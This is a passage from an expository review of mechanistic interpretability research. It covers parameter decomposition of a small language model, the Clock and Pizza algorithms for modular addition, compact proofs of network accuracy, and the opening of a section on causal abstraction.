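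Random masks test typical combinations of removals, but the third requirement covers all combinations. On language models, a decomposition trained only on random masks could do well on average, yet an optimiser could find masks that made its predictions worse than random guessing. The May 2026 version therefore trains against an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to look for damaging masks while the parts adapt to withstand them. It also adds the frequency penalty.

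### Why splitting a mechanism doesn't pay

A sparse autoencoder can lower its loss by covering a circle with many directions. Parameter decomposition can similarly lower the importance term in its loss by using more parts than necessary. Suppose one operation in a network copies a plane of activations unchanged. Two perpendicular rank-one parts do this exactly, but most activations need both of them. If there were instead eight parts, each copying activations along a line 22.5 degrees from the next, an activation on one of the lines would need only one part, so the importance term would be half as large.

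The masks make this unattractive. The eight parts add up to four times the original operation, so Δ must cancel three quarters of their sum. But Δ and the seven unneeded parts all have an importance of 0, so the adversary can remove Δ and keep all eight parts, which makes the output four times the correct length. If the adversary keeps only the needed part and the next two parts on one side, the output is 2.5 times the correct length and points about 20 degrees away from the correct direction.

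The same argument rules out a decomposition that memorises the data. One could invent a separate part for every training text and choose it to reproduce the network's output on that text alone. This lookup table would be perfect if researchers tested each text with only its own part switched on. It fails when other parts stay on, because they weren't designed to keep the output for that text unchanged.

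If one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the two sets together should give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of a whole behaviour, and eventually of the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough for that.

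### Mechanisms with more than one dimension

Some mechanisms need several rank-one parts. The attention heads in Haiku that compare the character count with the line width rotate a curve, and even rotating a plain circle takes at least two parts. Infinitely many pairs of parts can produce the same rotation, so neither part means much by itself. Other mechanisms span several weight matrices, but each rank-one part belongs to only one matrix.

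Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group the parts after training. Their clustering method starts with every part in its own group and merges groups to reduce

Σ sᵢ(log₂k + αrᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often the network needs group i, and rᵢ is how many rank-one parts the group contains. The first term is the cost of naming the groups needed on each input. The second is the cost of describing their contents, including any parts that the input doesn't need.

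The result depends on α. In a decomposition with 10,000 groups and α = 20, merging two parts that are needed equally often lowers the objective if each is needed at least 75 per cent of the times that the other is. With α = 5, the threshold falls to 43 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues did not search carefully for a good value of α, so the number of multidimensional mechanisms is partly a choice, as block size was for the featurizers of Fel and colleagues.

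The clustering also compares parts only at the same position in the text. It may never connect two parts of a mechanism if one acts on an earlier word and the other on a later word, even though attention moves information between words. Bushnaq and colleagues found most single parts easy enough to interpret and rarely used the groups, so their treatment of multidimensional mechanisms is still largely a plan.

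### Ten thousand live parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, allowing up to 38,912 parts. In the end, 9,972 parts were alive, meaning that each had an average importance above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 parts, or 2.1 per cent of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

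The saving comes from using few parts at a time. Each part consists of two directions, which take 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. Writing down all the live parts therefore takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the matrices themselves. The 205 parts used at one position take less than 0.8 million.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on the masking method. The table leaves out Δ. It gives the average loss in predicting the next token and the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

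| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses are close to the original's, but a small difference in loss can represent much of a model's training, because models learn most of what is easy early on. Using only the needed parts gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. An explanation based on those parts alone may not include what the model learned in the remaining seven eighths. For comparison, replacing the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries gave a model about as good as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq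 and colleagues decomposed every layer, but their model is far smaller, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

### The comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the closest alternative among methods based on activations. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can replace the MLP with it and trace how its features affect features in later layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to several later layers.

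Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their model at once and measured how much the loss rose. With each method trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition did better than transcoders at every level of sparsity, under three ways of counting what was active. But the test used the model's final predictions, which parameter decomposition is trained on, while transcoders usually learn to match the activations of one layer at a time.

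Parameter decomposition lost its advantage when the researchers also trained the transcoders on final predictions. One set of transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for parameter decomposition. But these transcoders had learned from the original model's activations. When each transcoder instead received activations containing the errors of earlier replacements, the best transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9. Transcoders trained with those errors present failed when they received the original model's activations. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both tests.

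This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors instead of learning what each MLP does. It is reasonable evidence that the weight parts are more faithful to the model's mechanisms, though the test favors them because their training had already exposed them to many kinds of partial replacement.

The weight parts were not clearly easier to understand than transcoders. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on final predictions.

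### A stable number of unstable parts

If weight parts split as dictionary features do, a larger decomposition should contain more live parts. Bushnaq and colleagues trained four decompositions, with half, one, two and four times the standard capacity. Each had between 6,500 and 7,000 live parts, whereas the transcoders used nearly all their entries. A part counts as live here if it becomes active at least once in a million tokens; the earlier figure of 9,972 used a different definition. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same across the four.

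A well-posed inventory should produce a flat count, and none of the dictionaries in the earlier sections did. For 57 per cent of the features in a small transcoder, a larger transcoder had at least two features with similar output directions, which is a sign of splitting. The figure for weight parts was 2.7 per cent. This comparison is harder to interpret than the flat count, because a part with no counterpart in the larger decomposition also counts as not having split.

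Many parts may well lack a counterpart when the decomposition is repeated with different random starting values. The researchers matched each part with the most similar part in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that parts read and 0.48 for those they write, but only 0.28 for whole rank-one parts. Grouping the parts into clusters raised that last figure only to 0.32. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, but transcoders trained on final predictions scored 0.44, so the kind of training may explain much of the difference.

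The number of parts is therefore much more stable across runs than the parts themselves. Some of the disagreement could come from arbitrary choices within a multidimensional mechanism, but good clusters should remove those, and the existing clusters hardly helped. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally faithful decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms, and they think faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. That priority is defensible for explaining or editing a behaviour, but a list that changes with the random seed can't be the list of the network's mechanisms.

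### Attention spread over several heads

The strongest case for splitting weights into parts comes from attention, which has been hard to break down with dictionary methods. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a model may spread one function across several heads. A part of a query or key matrix can cover all the heads in a layer.

In each head, the attention that one token pays to an earlier one depends on a score. Written in terms of the parts, the score is a sum over pairs, with one query part c and one key part c′ in each:

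Σ (a·Vc)(UcᵀRUc′)(a′·Vc′).

Here a is the current token's activation, a′ is the earlier token's, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the parts, and the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. The second layer has 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts, so there are 720 pairs.

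One head in that layer directs about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Earlier researchers would have called it the previous-token head and analysed it no further. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model needs both the largest query part and the largest key part on more than 96 per cent of tokens. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no noticeable effect.

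The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. The query part therefore contributes to two behaviours, and the key determines which one occurs.

Another query part shows why a list of labels isn't enough. It becomes active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, so "detector for those verbs" would be a reasonable label. But the model relies on it mostly when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is", because the query part affects attention only when a matching key part is active, and two key parts respond to those words. This combination is a crude detector that sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

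### Closing a bracket and editing an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced whole predictions. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts from the third and fourth MLPs lowers this to 0.046. The model then predicts other closing symbols instead, so it seems to retain the information that something is open, but not which symbol opened it.

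To find all the parts involved, the researchers searched for the smallest set that preserves the prediction. When they switched everything else off, 14 parts were enough, but the prediction failed completely once an adversary could switch other parts back on. When they included an adversary in the search, they found a far larger set. The model also predicts the bracket two tokens earlier, right after "u", and for that prediction the same kind of search kept 162 parts.

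The larger set reflects the original model more accurately. Removing the set's second-layer attention outputs from the original model cuts the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the set under adversarial masks has nearly the same effect (0.021). When everything outside the set is switched off instead, removing them leaves the probability near 1, so these outputs would have seemed unimportant in this simpler test.

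In the most practical experiment, the researchers found several parts in one MLP matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction that one of these parts writes with the direction for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Changing the prediction after every colon would not have worked, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

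Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common way of training a small addition to a model's weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on both measures. They describe the task as cherry-picked, since few behaviours have parts so neatly devoted to them. The experiment does show that someone can use a description of what a part does to predict the effect of changing it. That is better evidence of understanding than a convincing label, but it is only one example.

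### How strong should the adversary be?

The decomposition withstands only a limited attack. To test it, the researchers use an optimiser to adjust the masks of supposedly unneeded parts and measure how far the model's predictions diverge from the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of only about 8, so some combinations of these parts make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

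Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In superposition, circuits that aren't in use still add a little noise. Suppose 100 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01. Their signs mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.1 in size. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves about 50 positive ones, which add up to 0.5. That could change the output even though the network wasn't using any of these circuits.

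To prevent this, the evaluation makes the adversary use the same settings across a batch of 128 texts, so it can't tune them to the noise in a single text. The failure at 160 steps occurred despite this rule, so it probably reflects more than random interference. The authors think substantially better robustness is achievable.

The paper gives no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. It proposes that the decomposition should survive the removals a researcher would realistically perform. This works for editing, but it makes "mechanism" depend on the researcher's purposes. The number of adversarial steps is then similar to the sparsity coefficient λ in a sparse autoencoder, because stricter settings will count more parts as needed and nothing in the network determines the right value.

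### Mechanisms defined by removability

Defining a mechanism as something that can't be removed without changing the output also has problems that a better optimiser wouldn't solve. If a network has two ways of producing an answer and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. At least one must be marked as important, but it could be either. Marking only one satisfies the four requirements equally well whichever it is, but leaves a working mechanism out of the explanation.

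Removability also depends on the texts used to train the decomposition. If the model needs some part of its weights only on a kind of text that never occurs in those texts, nothing in the training would raise that part's importance above zero. The part could end up in Δ, or mixed into others. Mechanisms for rare behaviour are the most important ones to find for enumerative safety. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model for a chosen subset of texts. This might take less compute and would suit a narrow investigation, but they say it would not reveal all of the model's parts.

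The decomposition also leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which translate between tokens and activations. The decomposed matrices hold about 28 million of the 67 million parameters. This omission is less serious than it looks from the parameter counts, since each token's embedding is already a separate item you can look up.

More strangely, the description also leaves out the network that predicts each part's importance. Going by its published dimensions, that network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also uses the whole text, including words that come after the position in question. Researchers can check its predictions by removing parts, so they don't have to trust it. But the list of parts doesn't show when each one is needed, and the only general rule for that is inside the larger network, which nobody has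 interpreted.

### Another inventory?

Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the 10,000 most frequently used parts in about eight words each, based on up to 30 examples per part. The labels, such as "opening parentheses, brackets, braces, and quotes", look much like those in a feature dictionary. Some fail in familiar ways. The model found no clear pattern for one part, and its labels for others omit that those parts respond mainly to the second token in a text. Someone who read only the labels would have another inventory, with the same risk of overlooking anything that appears only when parts act together.

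The parts contain more information than their labels. A weight part specifies exactly what it reads and writes, whereas a feature's direction doesn't specify what the model does with it. In the attention layer, the sum over pairs also gives each pair's contribution to the score for any two tokens. The decomposition therefore describes a mechanism for that step, and the way it divides the computation could not have been derived from the activations alone.

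Most of the model's other interesting steps happen between the parts. Even in the pentagon, the five matrices don't explain how the network recovers the right feature, because the bias and the ReLU remove the interference from the other four. In the language model, thousands of MLP neurons lie between the parts of one matrix and those of the next, and each neuron can combine many parts nonlinearly. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs estimate how strongly one part influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them. The researchers present the parts as a basis for further analysis of mechanisms, which is a fair description.

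How much work remains depends on how many parts interact at the same neurons. If every part interacted with every other, ten thousand parts would give about 50 million pairs to describe. There is some reason to expect far fewer, because a network that stores unrelated facts in the same neurons does better if those facts don't interfere. The researchers made a rough estimate from how often two parts make large contributions to the same neurons at the same position. The result suggested simpler interactions than the worst case, though the researchers call the evidence far from definitive. A few parts are active almost everywhere and presumably interact with nearly all the others, so any full account would have to describe those few first.

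## Modular addition and maximum-finding: algorithms backed by proofs

Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights into parts, but these parts leave out most of what happens at the nonlinear neurons between them. Researchers have also described the nonlinear steps in much smaller networks, each trained on one arithmetic task. For some of these networks, they have proved how much of the network's accuracy the description guarantees.

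### Adding numbers on a circle

To add two numbers modulo p, you add them and keep the remainder after dividing by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

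The network places each number on several circles and adds angles. On one circle, the steps are:

1. The embedding turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b into (cos wb, sin wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
2. The attention layer and the MLP compute the point for the sum, using
 cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
 sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
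3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc,
 which is largest when c is correct.
4. The network adds these scores over all its circles and outputs the c with the highest total.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°. The point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The cosine formula gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the sine formula gives 0.88 + 0.10 ≈ 0.97 (the terms are rounded after adding). The result, (−0.22, 0.97), is the point for 2, the correct answer. The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6.

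One circle is precise enough for seven numbers, but not for 113 or for Haiku's character counts. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, an answer that is one too high scores only −0.39 on average.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account by replacing parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts. Five cosine waves, one per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. When they kept only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines, the network's loss fell by half. When they removed only those ten directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

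The simplified version performs better than the original network, so the account is not an exact copy of it. The parts of the network that the account omits slightly harm performance on this task. Of the 512 neurons, 79 did not fit a single frequency well. The researchers identified the quantities that enter and leave the MLP, but did not work out how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

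Knowing the algorithm did let Nanda and colleagues detect progress that they couldn't see in the network's behaviour. The network first memorised its training pairs and started to do well on new ones only much later. They measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own and found that the network built the algorithm gradually between 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while its loss on new pairs stayed high.

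### Clock and Pizza

Networks with equally good answers may get them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version whose attention is fixed, so that it always gives the two numbers equal weight. That version used another algorithm, which they named the Pizza:

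1. Place a and b on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.
3. Double the midpoint's angle in the MLP. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
4. Score each answer c by |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

Modulo 7, the midpoint for 5 + 4 lies at 231.4°. Doubling this angle and subtracting a full turn gives 102.9°, the angle of 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 51.4°, which also doubles to 102.9°. The sum 6 + 3 also equals 2, but its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The Pizza therefore scores the correct answer 0.90 for 5 + 4, 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.22 for 6 + 3, whereas the Clock scores it 1 each time.

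The Pizza algorithm is weakest when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoints of such pairs crowd together near the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular differences between a and b. The full network has six circles and makes no errors. Three of the circles are partners of the other three, arranged so that inputs far apart on one circle are close together on its partner.

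With one circle kept, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in this network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to classify networks automatically. The first compares how the output responds to small changes in a and in b. These responses should match in a Pizza network, and their similarity was 99 per cent in the Pizza example and 33 per cent in the Clock example. The second measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, and was 0.17 for the Pizza example and 0.85 for the Clock example. As the researchers moved from fixed towards ordinary attention, the trained networks changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock.

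The two algorithms start from the same features. A list with the entry "a and b lie on circles" is true of both networks, but it omits the fact that one of them has trouble with opposite pairs. The two algorithms also do not account for every network trained on this task. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained.

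### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that they are not. They study what the MLP's neurons receive just before the ReLU. In the first layer, most neurons receive something close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron of a given frequency, the whole group receives only two independent numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and they fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group receives all four coordinates of a and b, which lie on a torus (the surface of a ring). The Clock's single circle for a + b can't arise from such neurons.

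Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of the original Clock networks and found the disc in it, with two dimensions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variance. They also trained 703 networks of each architecture. Most neurons had nearly equal phases with both ordinary and fixed attention. The two kinds of attention were about 0.03 apart on a statistical measure of distance that is zero for identical distributions. Both were at least 0.17 from networks that receive a and b side by side without attention, and those networks learned the torus.

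This is strong evidence against a first layer that computes the Clock's circle, but weaker evidence that networks with the two kinds of attention don't differ. In the paper's appendix, the similarity of responses to a and b still separates the two kinds well, though not in every case. The paper also reports that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond to a + b directly, as multiplication would produce. These networks seem to use mostly the Pizza algorithm, with a little of the Clock.

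The disagreement disappears at a more abstract level, where one description is true of both algorithms. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes all these networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that the remainders after division by 5 and by 7 together identify any number below 35. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, so the networks combine rough positions on several circles, and the number of circles they need grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The abstract description doesn't predict that 6 + 3 will get a weaker score than 5 + 4, so someone who wants to foresee errors needs the more detailed one.

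### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The evidence for these algorithms is good fits and successful replacements, and researchers can disagree about how good that evidence must be. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a stricter test, turning an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b.

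The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length, the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and its tightness, b divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but takes an enormous number of operations. Claiming only that the accuracy is at least zero requires no computation, but the bound is uninformative. A good explanation of the network should allow a proof that is both short and tight.

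Researchers usually test an explanation by setting the unexplained parts of the network to zero or to their average. In a compact proof, they instead assume those parts take the values that would hurt accuracy most. These parts therefore lower the accuracy that the proof guarantees, and nobody has to judge whether they are small enough to ignore.

Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting values, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

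The head's algorithm is to attend more to larger numbers and copy what it attends to. On average, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by 3.4. For the input 20, 23, 5, 22, the head gives about 76 per cent of its attention to 23, 22 per cent to 22 and 2 per cent to 20. Copying in those proportions makes 23 the most likely output. Copying works less reliably for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about one input in ten thousand.

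The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table lists four of them, with the number of operations rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also avoid checking every set of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
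| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second strategy works because attention produces a weighted average. The network is right on an input if it is right on every simpler input made from the same numbers that keeps the largest and last numbers and contains at most one other. The program therefore checks on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴, using the worst ordering of the numbers in each case.

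The shorter proofs rely on the algorithm itself. Since attention depends almost only on the size of the number attended to, the program can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case for the group. It also bounds parts of the calculation separately, which loses accuracy when the parts depend on the same number. Suppose one part contributes +5 when that number is A and −5 when it is B, while another contributes −5 for A and +5 for B. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. The refinement in the table moves the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other before taking minimums, which recovers the true total of 0 in this example.

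Gross and colleagues found that proofs that leave fewer quantities unexplained tend to be shorter. Among proofs of the same kind, they also found tighter bounds for networks that fit the explanation better, though this relationship is moderate at best, with an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations found by any method, because both accuracy and simplicity can be scored in a single framework.

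The score also depends on the proof writer's skill. One refinement to the proof doubled the guaranteed accuracy without changing the network, so a loose bound does not by itself show that an explanation is poor. The detailed explanation helped less than one might expect in this small setting. Its proof was sixteen times shorter than the one for the strategy that checks three numbers at a time, but the guaranteed accuracy was 25 percentage points lower. Shorter proofs would matter more with a large vocabulary. If the vocabulary grew a thousandfold, the work would grow about a billionfold for the longer proof and a millionfold for the shorter ones.

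### Small errors with no known structure

Gross and colleagues identify one main obstacle to shorter proofs. A network's attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices together. Describing the product by a single direction on each side leaves only a small error, since that component is about 600 times as large as the next. To avoid computing the product, they tried to simplify each of the four matrices separately and then bound the combined error. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

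A rough calculation shows how this happens. Multiplying four of these matrices involves three nested sums of 32 terms each, so each entry of the product is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms. If the errors in these terms are equal in size and random in sign, most of them cancel, and the total error is typically about 181 times the error in a single term. A proof that doesn't use information about the signs must allow for all 32,768 errors having the same sign, which gives about 181 times the typical total. The gap widens with each additional matrix.

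Bushnaq and colleagues could limit the adversary that exploited such small contributions, but someone writing a proof cannot. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's small errors cancel. If so, even a complete explanation of the algorithm would not give a short, tight proof.

They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees, which treat errors as independent unless there is a known reason not to. This would remove the factor of 181 from the calculation above. But it would also give up the certainty of a proof, and errors that cancel on ordinary inputs may not cancel on unusual ones.

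### A neuron as one rectangle under a curve

Maximum-finding transformers of this kind have no MLP, which was the part of the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, but only by trying every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how the MLP does this in Pizza networks with 512 neurons.

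They found that each neuron has one main frequency and a phase φ. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) and adds it to the score of answer c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ). The phase in the output weight is almost exactly twice the phase in the input, with an R² above 0.99. The phases of the neurons are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. These patterns make sense in the light of an identity:

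∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The MLP approximates the integral on the left as a student might, by adding up rectangles under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

Five neurons are enough to approximate the integral roughly. For a + b = 0 and c = 0, with phases at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, the ReLU outputs are 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31. The three active neurons have weights of 1, −0.81 and −0.81, so the weighted outputs sum to 0.5. Multiplying this sum by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, gives 0.63, compared with an exact value of 0.67.

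This explanation makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without running it on every pair of inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so a rectangle's height differs from the curve's by at most twice the horizontal distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these limits over all the neurons takes work proportional to the number of parameters, and Yip and colleagues obtained bounds small enough to be informative. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

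The bounds are still loose. For the five neurons above, the same reasoning gives an error bound of 3.9, although the actual error is 0.04. With 116 evenly spaced neurons, roughly the spacing Yip and colleagues measured for one frequency, the bound is 0.17. These bounds apply to the MLP's output, so they don't by themselves give the accuracy of the whole network.

The same study helps explain why the Clock and the Pizza are hard to tell apart from outputs alone. Pizza networks use extra circles at twice each main frequency, which compensate for the weak scores of nearly opposite pairs, so their final scores look more like a Clock's than the Pizza formula predicts.

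A dictionary of features for such a network could at best list the circles for a and b and the circles for the sum. Yip and colleagues also describe how the network averages two points, doubles the angle, and compares the result with each answer, and they give a limit on the error in the doubling. They explain that labelling the neurons separately would fail because each neuron's output is the height of one rectangle, which has no meaning apart from the others. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a shorter version of the work, contrasts this with the common view of neurons as on-off switches.

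### Proofs for larger networks

Later researchers have extended compact proofs to other tasks more than to larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds for modular addition and for more general group operations, the family of mathematical rules that includes modular addition. In both cases, more detailed explanations gave better bounds. The paper identifies writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to larger models. So far, researchers have derived bounds from mechanisms only for small networks trained on a single task, like the one-layer transformers with 512 neurons that Yip and colleagues studied. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 8,000 times as many weights as a maximum-finding transformer.

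The crosscoder work tries to connect such proofs with feature dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder's features belong to one layer, but a crosscoder's features are shared across layers, so a proof based on a crosscoder involves relating fewer separate dictionaries.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a much narrower guarantee: that an observation about attention on one input still holds for a limited range of changes to that input. They calculate with a geometric description of the whole set of possible activations, which can certify, for example, that the most attended tokens stay the same throughout the set. Such certificates can catch observations that were accidents of one example, but they don't cover inputs outside the chosen range.

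### Short algorithms and language

Modular addition and maximum-finding each have a rule that fits on one line, and a network that does them well may have a short description for that reason alone. Language has no comparable rule. Nanda and colleagues similarly caution that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits, and that analyzing even their small model took a great deal of manual effort.

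Theory supports part of this objection. The usual theory of classifiers predicts that a network will use one fewer dimension than there are possible answers, which would be 96 dimensions for addition modulo 97. Networks trained on modular addition instead use a circle, which needs only two. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, attribute this to the pressure during training to keep weights small, combined with the structure of the task, since going round a circle has the same structure as adding modulo 97. A list of unrelated facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, has no such structure for a network to exploit.

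One reply is that language models do contain some short algorithms, such as the one Llama uses to add numbers represented on several circles. This supports proofs about particular components, but leaves open how much of a language model consists of them.

A better reply is that a proof only has to be short compared with checking every input. Bushnaq and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. A proof that used each of the model's 67 million weights a million times would still be far shorter than running the model on all of those texts. On this view, the lack of a short algorithm doesn't rule out a practical proof, because the proof could list unrelated facts in a long table. The harder problem is tightness, because small errors can add up across a language model's many layers. Even the one-layer transformers' guaranteed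 accuracy fell by a quarter when the proof used the algorithm in detail.

Proofs also need a formal statement of what the network should do. Gross and colleagues' method works for any score that someone can define, including the average error in predicting the next token over a specified distribution of texts. The correct output is easy to define when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of deception. Without one, even a short and tight proof about a language model could not rule deception out.

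## Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps: an algorithm that fits any network

When a network is too large for compact proofs, researchers usually support the claim that it runs some algorithm by intervening. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the two outputs still agree. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it in *Causal Abstraction* to describe many interpretability methods, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. But if researchers can choose the corresponding change without any restrictions, they can make a network agree with algorithms that it doesn't run.

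### An interchange intervention by hand

Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c, and the hypothesis is that it does so in two steps. It first adds a and b to get s, then multiplies s by c. The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c,

and it outputs (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which equals (a + b) × c. Neither neuron holds s alone, but (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals s and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals c. These two formulas form an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the neurons' values into new coordinates. The hypothesis assigns the first coordinate to s.

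An interchange intervention takes a base input, here (1, 2, 3), and a source input, here (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the researcher runs the base input but replaces its s, which is 3, with the source's s, which is 9. The output becomes 9 × 3 = 27. In the network, the same intervention works as follows:

1. Run both inputs. The hidden values are (6, 0) for the base and (15, 3) for the source.
2. Apply the map, which gives (3, 3) and (9, 6).
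3. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (9, 3).
4. Undo the map to get the hidden values (12, 6).
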